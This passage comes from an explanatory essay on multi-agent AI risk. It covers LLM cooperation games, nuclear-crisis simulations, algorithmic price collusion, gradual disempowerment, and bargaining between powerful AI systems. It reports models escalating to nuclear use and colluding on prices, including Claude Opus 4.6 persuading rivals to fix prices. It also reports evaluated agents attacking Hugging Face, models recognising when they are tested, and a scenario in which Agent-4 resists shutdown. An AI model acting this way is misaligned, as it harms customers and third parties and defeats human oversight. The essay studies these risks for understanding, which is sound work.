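The newcomer had to face the same neighbours every month. Many AI agents will instead deal with strangers they never meet again, which removes the threat of retaliation, but reputation can take the place of that threat. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether agents would develop a use of reputation on their own.

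In one experiment, 12 agents each started with 10 units of a resource and were paired at random, never with the same partner twice. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give units to the other, who received double the amount. Donors saw how the recipient had behaved recently, and agents alternated between donor and recipient each round. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents joined them, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations. The process resembles how users might drop an assistant that does badly and copy a neighbour's.

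If nobody gave anything, each agent would finish with 10 units, while if every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with more than 30,000. But a donor lost whatever it gave, and the recipient could never give anything back to that donor.

Theory suggests that reputation can solve this if donors know recipients' records often enough. Suppose that helping costs *c*, the help is worth *b*, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. Helping only those with good records can keep out free riders if *q* × *b* is larger than *c*. In this game *b* is twice *c*, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. But agents that help everyone do just as well as agents that check records, so they can become common, and free riders can then exploit them. A stable norm has to require donors to refuse recipients with bad records, and must not count the refusal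 against the donor.

Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to such a norm. Over the generations, they found increasingly elaborate ways to reward generosity and punish free riders, and ended with much higher scores than agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o agents did worst and became more distrustful over time. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to punish others, only the Claude agents benefited. But results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently because early strategies differed.

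In all these societies, every agent used the same model, which probably made generosity safer than it would be in a mixed group. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study by Payne in which different models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them among hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. *CoopEval* (2026) also cites evidence that earlier language models were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate.

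### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 simulation puts models in a much more hostile situation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. Every turn, both sides chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

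At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level (a game against itself counts as two appearances):

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
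| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading without an explanation of the rules. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, whereas Gemini chose all-out war once.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a massive nuclear strike. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

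No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even the smallest. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make concessions harder to learn than escalation. A simpler explanation is that conceding meant losing territory immediately. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. But the rules didn't force the players to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing.

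*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them far more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

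Part of the difference arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which two players made about 16 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it, which is half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest of the difference could come from the scoring, the particular models, or the way each side provokes the other.

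Some evidence suggests that models make worse choices as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A score for the civilian casualties the models' strikes would cause rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that asked a single question at the start of a crisis would have missed this increase. All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets, but Llama did so about four times as often as Gemini.

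### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers are supposed to compete, so cooperation between their pricing programs harms customers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple learning programs competed by setting prices. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude. They also learned to punish a rival for cutting its price, then gradually return to high prices.

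The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they identified likely users by sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average at stations with local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did.

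Stations that adopted the pricing software but had no local competitors gained nothing. This counts against the idea that the software simply judged demand better, because a local monopolist would have benefited from that too. Where two competing stations both adopted it, margins began to rise only about a year later, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other. But the economists inferred which stations used the software and never observed how it set prices, so the evidence for learned collusion is indirect.

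Language models can also keep prices high. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had colluded more openly when running a simulated vending machine business, by persuading its rivals to fix prices. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the experiment shows what the model can do under pressure for profit rather than what it would do by default.

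### Outside the laboratory

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators later traced the start of this "flash crash" to an investment firm's program for selling about $4.1 billion of stock market futures, which are contracts tied to share prices. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

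In one period of 14 seconds, the fast programs traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Each program was following its instructions, and someone testing any one of them alone would probably not have predicted the crash. Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders, including on that day.

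Agents based on language models now trade too, though most of the evidence comes from small or artificial markets. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with sellers' agents. When the right sellers were easy to find, the best models got customers close to the best possible result. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as better quality. If real customers' agents behave this way, sellers will invest in speed. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents successfully traded real belongings, but they acted for colleagues who had little reason to cheat one another.

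In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

### How far do simulations carry over?

Most of the experiments above allowed only moves that the experimenters had thought of. Agents in GovSim can choose how much to take and what to say, and Payne's models had 30 actions to choose from. Limiting the moves can hide cooperation as well as danger. When Jensen and colleagues added the option "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The original options, cooperating or not cooperating, had left out the conditional deals that real negotiators spend most of their time on.

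Results also depend on wording. GovSim's three stories have the same arithmetic, but models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is simpler because the agents only have to think about fish, not both sheep and grass. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The countries' real policies may explain some of this difference, but they don't explain another study that Jensen and colleagues cite, in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

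Even identical prompts can produce different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Many experiments use only five runs per condition, which is too few to measure a rate accurately. If a group of agents succeeds half the time, five runs will produce at most one success, or at least four, in 37.5 per cent of cases. Comparing two models requires many more runs and several versions of the prompt.

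Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. It is unclear how this affects the results of simulations, since a model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching, or more ruthlessly if it thinks it is only playing a game.

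Recognising a particular game has a similar effect. Overfishing is a textbook example of a shared resource problem, and a model trained on such texts may repeat their advice without understanding it. This could be another reason for the better results with the lake. Payne based his two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He argues that this didn't determine the results, because the three models behaved so differently under the same description. But they could all have been imitating different parts of Cold War writing.

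Experimenters often give every agent in a group the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in GovSim so that differences in ability don't lead some agents to dominate others. This makes the effect of a change easier to measure, but it removes differences that real groups will often have. The results could be too optimistic, because copies share habits, as the untrained drivers did, or too pessimistic, because copies share mistakes and have no more careful neighbour to warn them. A group of copies is still the right thing to test for a company that runs a thousand copies of one model.

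A language model has nothing to lose in a simulated war. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain leaders during real crises, and that models may not fully inherit this restraint. This difference matters most when models stand in for people. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison with 20 datasets on human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. The difference matters less when a simulation tests an AI agent that someone might deploy, because the deployed agent would have no more to lose than its simulated copy. But the agent may still behave differently once deployed if it can tell simulation from reality.

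People and companies will also change their behaviour once AI agents are in use. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend the example of the restaurant assistants by supposing that restaurants respond by overbooking, and many people can't get a table. The assistants would have seemed successful in a test where restaurants never changed their rules. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want tests in which the other parties adapt. Such tests would help, but experimenters would still have to guess how quickly people and institutions would respond.

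The pricing experiments seem most likely to carry over to deployment. Calvano and colleagues found that programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating, and the petrol data are consistent with real programs having done the same. The simulation resembled the market in the ways that mattered, since in both cases the programs were designed to seek profit, could only set prices and faced rivals that kept adjusting. Payne's games have not been checked against real-world data. His own results suggest caution, because the restraint GPT-5.2 showed in the open-ended games did not carry over to the others.

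## Could people lose control without any AI trying to take it?

The pricing programs at German petrol stations did what the station owners wanted, and drivers paid more. Some researchers worry about a much larger version of this. In their scenario, companies, governments and households each hand decisions to AI systems for good reasons, and the systems do roughly what they are told. After some decades, people can no longer change course. They argue this could happen without any AI system seeking power on purpose, although one that did would make it worse.

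### Who delegates to whom

Delegation means handing decisions from people to AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort it by how many people delegate and how many systems they delegate to. A town's shops can illustrate all four kinds:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | A grocer has an assistant order her stock | A grocer has one system order stock, another set prices and another hire staff |
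| **Several people or organisations** | Three grocers share a system that plans deliveries | Every grocer has her own systems, which deal with one another and with the suppliers' systems |

An organisation counts as one if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as a single person.

People could lose control without any AI trying to take it if many people each run their own systems, because nobody chooses the combination or can inspect all of it. Suppose every grocer in a town has AI systems that hoard flour when they see others hoarding, and the town runs out of bread. Each system followed its owner's instructions, and switching one off leaves the others hoarding. Control is easier to keep when there is only one owner or one system. A grocer whose only AI assistant orders a thousand melons can find out why and switch it off. If she has several systems, the fault may lie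 in how they interact, but she chose them all and can stop them all. Grocers who share a system may disagree about what it is for, but they have only one system to inspect.

In a more dangerous example from Critch and Krueger, one group runs a powerful AI system that is safe only because it lacks some ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that provides this ability. The first group's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes dangerous, although neither group built a dangerous system.

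Critch and Krueger also argue that if one person or group delegates to one AI system, that arrangement won't last long. Once a powerful system works well, outsiders will want a say in how it is used, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to imitate it. Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would cope. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, but generals in the First World War sent men against machine guns with tactics from an earlier age.

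### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which many people delegate to many AI systems. Software firms sell assistants that advise managers on running a business more profitably. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and they automate most of their own work. Companies that don't do this fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so those in materials, construction, property and power start to trade mostly with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls the production web, can supply all of one another's needs without buying from anyone else.

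Most of the companies' workers retire on generous terms, and everybody enjoys cheap goods. But the software was trained on whatever made companies productive in the early years, and nobody can read the goals it learned. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. The courts are no help, because competition cases depend on harm to consumers and prices are low. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies go on to use up resources that people need but machines don't, first farmland and drinking water and finally oxygen.

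Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time because, Critch argues, competition replaces whatever is slow, whoever is doing it. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if one member wanders off for a while, and persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person.

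But Critch chose the ending of every version, so he shows that several routes could lead to it without showing that it is likely. The early steps of the production web are easy to believe because each benefits whoever takes it. It is harder to see why the companies would keep destroying farmland when their owners, their customers and every government wanted them to stop.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story and summarizes it in four steps. First, useful AI spreads. Competition then shifts control to it, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another. People fail to agree on when to slow down. Finally, the companies need nothing from people, so they have no commercial reason to protect them. In this version people might still be able to shut the companies down, but doing so would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

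In one of their smaller stories, a free program uses public information to predict whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, so the people it marks as risky can't find work, and some of them steal. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest leads it to rate similar people as riskier. No single employer or police force could stop this cycle by dropping the program.

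In the other story, governments use software to negotiate treaties, and the software learns from how much officials use it. It pleases the officials by settling small disputes, but it makes the treaties increasingly complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell put this story in a different category from the production web because one company made the software and could be held responsible for it.

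### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the idea its name, starts from the premise that all three serve people tolerably well today, partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so companies need people both to produce and to buy. Governments need taxpayers, and they rely on officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Ideas also depend on people to spread them, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

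People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that the institutions' dependence on people matters more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there. Their best evidence is that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because its democracy was already well established.

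The next premise is that AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sums were worth doing. AI may learn to do that too. People might also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which would make them even easier to replace. Rising pay wouldn't be reassuring, because Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

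This premise requires AI to keep improving until it can do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while people were still needed for some essential work, those who could do it would have a strong bargaining position, but everyone else might not.

Kulveit and colleagues add that some incentives are already bad for people, and that AI systems may follow them more effectively. For example, media companies gain by holding people's attention, and AI could learn which content each person can't stop watching or reading.

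The losses in different areas could also reinforce one another. Companies can use their profits to influence both the governments that are expected to restrain them and the public opinion that is expected to restrain governments, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one area can also make the losses in another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could then live without wages, but they would depend on the government's payments, and the government would need their cooperation less because it would no longer rely on their taxes.

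This process could end in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what the economy does. If the American economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, consumer spending would fall from 70 to 14 per cent of GDP. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach, since it requires only that people's spending grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

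People could lose control this way even if each AI system did exactly what its principal asked, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification of AI risks, similarly describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents. It argues that much of the remedy depends on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

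### A market that selects against human review

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to companies that give it up. To see how fast this could happen, suppose firms that let AI systems act without human review have 10 per cent of a market and grow by 10 per cent a period. The other firms grow by only 5 per cent because a person checks every important decision.

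The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 9. Each period multiplies it by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The groups are equal in size when this factor has multiplied the ratio by 9, which takes ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 47 periods. The same formula gives the time for other growth rates:

| Growth without review | Growth with review | Periods until firms without review have half the market |
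|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 16 |
| 10% | 5% | 47 |
| 7.5% | 5% | 93 |
| 10% | 9.6% | 603 |
| 5% | 5% | Never |

No firm intends this result, and none has to change its policy for it to happen. The firms that keep review grow about tenfold over 47 periods, so their managers see sales rise throughout. Over the same periods, if decisions are proportional to sales, the share that a person checks falls from 90 to 50 per cent. It would fall faster if some firms copied their more successful rivals.

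A rule can stop this by cancelling the advantage, for example with a charge on unreviewed decisions that cuts the growth of firms without review to 5 per cent. Market shares then stay where they are when the rule begins. A rule introduced at the start keeps firms without review at 10 per cent of the market, but one introduced after 47 periods keeps them at half, and only a harsher rule would reduce their share. If a rule removes only half the advantage, these firms still reach half the market, but they take roughly twice as long, 93 periods.

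The rule also has to apply almost everywhere. Suppose firms with 1 per cent of the world market are in countries that let them skip review, and they grow by 10 per cent per period while everyone else grows by 5 per cent. They would have half the market after about 99 periods. Kulveit and colleagues fear a result like this, in which the most powerful economies are those where people have the least influence. They regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. A company might, for instance, pay someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns more generally that compliance can increase while the harm moves elsewhere.

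The example assumes that review only hurts firms, which favours the pessimists. If unreviewed AI systems sometimes signed ruinous contracts, firms that kept review might grow faster, and competition would then select for review.

### Would aligned AI systems warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged Critch on the step where people fail to notice the danger and agree on a response. He asked why an automated chief executive that really wants what its shareholders want wouldn't explain the situation to the board while there is still time. It could also help negotiate a way out with other companies, since they are all heading for the same disaster. Christiano thinks the companies in the story are simply misaligned with their owners.

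Another researcher, Carl Shulman, similarly thought that governments would probably act in time if they had AI advisers that told them the truth. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly 40 per cent of the world's economic output, and their governments can overrule any company. They have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

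Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. Suppose a company's board meets its automated chief executive every week to explain what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system which keeps you happy with each decision while moving further from what you want is a textbook case of misalignment.

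They are partly arguing about a word, but they also disagree about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people involved. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is very small. In his example, one investor saves 95 per cent of his income while the average investor saves 99 per cent. He estimated that the first investor's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his case. The fourth row of the table above has about the same relative gap, since 9.6 is 96 per cent of 10 and 95 is about 96 per cent of 99. In that row, firms without review need about 600 periods to reach half the market.

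Christiano seems right that a very rich economy could easily afford to provide for people. But asking people what they want may be a much greater burden than feeding them, if an AI system can make a thousand decisions while a person reads about one. The board in Critch's scenario stopped meeting to save time, and nobody knows how much slower a company becomes when its board insists on understanding what the company does.

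A truthful warning also helps only if those who hear it prefer to stop. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard exactly and still race when it is low enough. The governments Shulman describes would have a stronger reason to act, because their own members' lives would be at risk. But in the gradual story, the danger may not become clear until stopping would require large sacrifices.

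Critch's estimate of this risk has risen. In the exchange with Shulman, he gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that humans would go extinct this century through a gradual race to give up control, and a chance of no more than about 3 per cent that a single AI would take over. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. These figures are one researcher's judgements and don't come from a model that others could check.

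### Would owners, voters and customers keep control?

One objection is that people could keep their influence even if AI did all the work, because the law may still give them power. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, human or AI, and voters can dismiss a government. Politicians compete for the votes of retired people, who do no paid work.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Checking for these is useful, provided we check whether they work in practice. In the hospital scenario described earlier, managers could still legally switch off the scheduling systems, but few of their staff could draw up a schedule by hand.

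Defenders of the gradual story reply that legal rights are worth less when power moves elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and well represented but still lost power to the new entrepreneurs. Similarly, politicians might keep voting on laws that AI systems had drafted and only AI systems could explain. As for retired people, their governments still need everyone else's work. But the landowners mostly lost influence without becoming destitute, so their history supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

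Another objection is that markets won't drift away from what people want, because competition also rewards serving them. A café that makes bad coffee loses customers, even if it is automated. However, markets serve people according to what they can spend, and most people get their money from work. If wages disappeared and companies did most of the buying, competition would mainly reward serving companies.

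Those companies would still have owners, as Christiano pointed out. Competition may force companies to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. If ordinary people owned a large part of the companies, or could tax them, an economy with no human workers could still benefit them. Most people own few shares today, so for them the outcome would depend mainly on taxes, and therefore on whether governments still listened to them.

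### How much do companies delegate already?

Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about people handing over tasks to AI rather than authority. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface involved handing over whole tasks, compared with about half of use in its chat app. The difference is partly because companies use the interface to build Claude into their own software.

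Anthropic's February 2026 study of its programming agent, Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in, so they still review the agent's work, but less than before. Programmers can usually undo a mistake, so managers may be slower to give up approval where mistakes can't be undone.

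Some companies, such as Walmart, also let AI agents negotiate small contracts. But none of this shows who decides what a company does. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money the systems spend unsupervised. Those numbers would be more informative than counts of automated tasks. A company where AI writes all the code but people choose every product might have given up less control than one that automated far fewer tasks but lets AI decide whom to hire and where to invest.

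## What happens if powerful AI systems bargain with one another and with people?

In the gradual scenario, people hand over control one decision at a time, without a fight. But powerful AI systems might have aims that clash with people's or with one another's, and then the parties would have to strike a deal or fight. The best-known account of that choice, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), concerns states. War harms both sides, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on a division like the one they expect from the war. Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational or who leave the suffering to others, and asks why rational leaders who consider all the harm would still fail to agree.

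### A deal that both sides prefer

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as a large group of data centres. A would win a conflict with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

The width of this range, 0.2, is the two sides' combined cost of fighting. If A were stronger, the range would move in A's favour but stay just as wide. Fearon therefore rejects some common explanations of war, such as the absence of a world government or a leader's belief that the gains exceed the costs. They explain why a state might threaten to fight, but not why the other side fails to buy it off.

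One thing that can prevent a deal is private information. Suppose A may be stronger than it looks, with a 0.8 chance of winning, and B puts the probability of this at 40 per cent. A strong A would get 0.7 by fighting and refuses anything less. B can make one offer:

| B offers A | If A is weaker (60%) | If A is stronger (40%) | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A accepts, B keeps 0.5 | They fight, B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.34 |
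| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.30 |

B does better on average by offering 0.5 and accepting a 40 per cent risk of conflict. It would make the safe offer only if it thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that A was strong. Tom's assistant took the same kind of gamble when it asked Maria for £10,000.

B is more careful when fighting would do more damage. If the damage to each side exceeded 0.15, B would offer enough to satisfy a strong A. More destructive weapons can therefore make this kind of conflict rarer, though worse when it happens.

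A can't solve the problem by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same to get 0.7 instead of 0.5. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, perhaps partly because Japan's army had kept its abilities secret, while Britain, Japan's ally, knew better. Parties who expect to bargain again are more believable because they have a reputation to protect, but after a fight for lasting control there may be no further bargaining.

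### When one side is growing stronger

Even parties who know everything about each other may fight if they can't trust each other's promises. Suppose the data centres yield 1 unit a year for ten years, and a war would settle who gets all the remaining output. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of that output by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 next year, when it finishes a new AI model.

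If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it waits, A can give it at most 1 this year. After that, B's chance of winning is only 0.1, which just covers the cost of fighting, so its threat to fight is worth nothing. A could promise B a third of the later income, and both would prefer that to war. But A would gain by breaking the promise as soon as it had the new model, so B attacks now.

The outcome is different if A gains the same strength gradually:

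| Year | A's chance of winning | Value to B of fighting | What A must give B that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 65% | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 onwards | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Each payment covers what B loses by waiting one more year, and none exceeds the year's income. A doesn't have to promise anything about later years, because B can still threaten to fight then. The sudden jump would require a payment of 3 in a year that yields 1. On this reasoning, how fast AI shifts power matters at least as much as how much it shifts, and rapid self-improvement is dangerous for bargaining even if everyone can see it happening.

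Fearon traces two other kinds of war to the same lack of trust. One occurs when striking first brings a large advantage. If A would win with probability 0.8 by attacking first and 0.4 if B attacked first, A would need at least 0.7 to hold back and B at least 0.5. No split can provide both, because they add up to more than 1. Cyberattacks could create this situation if the first successful one disabled the other side's defences.

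The other concerns things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. Computing power is a modern example. B knows that if it hands over some of its data centres to keep the peace, A will be stronger the next time they negotiate.

### Things that can't be divided

Fearon finds a third explanation, that some things don't allow a compromise, less convincing. His example is which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. The loser could receive money or land instead, or the parties could draw lots. In the first example above, a lottery that gave A everything with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting. Two AI systems that trusted the same simulator could even simulate their war and accept the result.

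But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.3, so it will keep its word only if something binds it. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible goods are really another case of promises that the other side can't trust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to states, likewise argues that such promises are the larger problem and that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

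### What changes when AI systems do the bargaining

AI systems might reveal private information better than states can. An AI system could let the other side read its code or test a copy, while a government can't let others inspect its leaders' minds. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies programs that can read one another and reveal what they know only if certain conditions are met. Such conditions are useful because a party that reveals its strengths may also reveal its vulnerabilities.

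The other side would still have to know that the copy was genuine, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what a language model will do from its internal workings. Disclosure also has to benefit the party that discloses. In the example with two offers, a strong A gets 0.7 whether it fights or settles, so it gains nothing by proving its strength unless B offers more in return. If B offered 0.75 to a proven strong A and 0.5 otherwise, B's own average payoff would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

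Fast communication helps too, since AI systems could exchange thousands of offers in the time a human negotiator takes to read one. But they may have more to disagree about, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can change within months, and there are no past wars between AI systems from which to estimate the odds.

If an AI system could bind itself to keep a promise, the growing side in the ten-year example could guarantee its rival a share and avoid the war. But *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that the same ability makes threats more effective. In the first example, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. If A irrevocably commits to accept no less than 0.65, B does best to take the remaining 0.35. If B commits first to no less than 0.45, A does best to take 0.55. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other, and if both commit at the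 same time, their demands add up to 1.1 and they fight.

Some researchers look for ways to limit the damage when this happens. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an arrangement that leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely. A would then get at least 0.55 and B at least 0.35, even though their demands were incompatible. The result depends on assumptions that the researchers are still trying to relax.

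### A scenario with four rival AI systems

All of these problems appear in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in January 2026. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain, the leading American company, has two domestic rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, resists when people try to shut it down. The scenario also assumes alignment is slightly easier and the American government reacts somewhat more competently.

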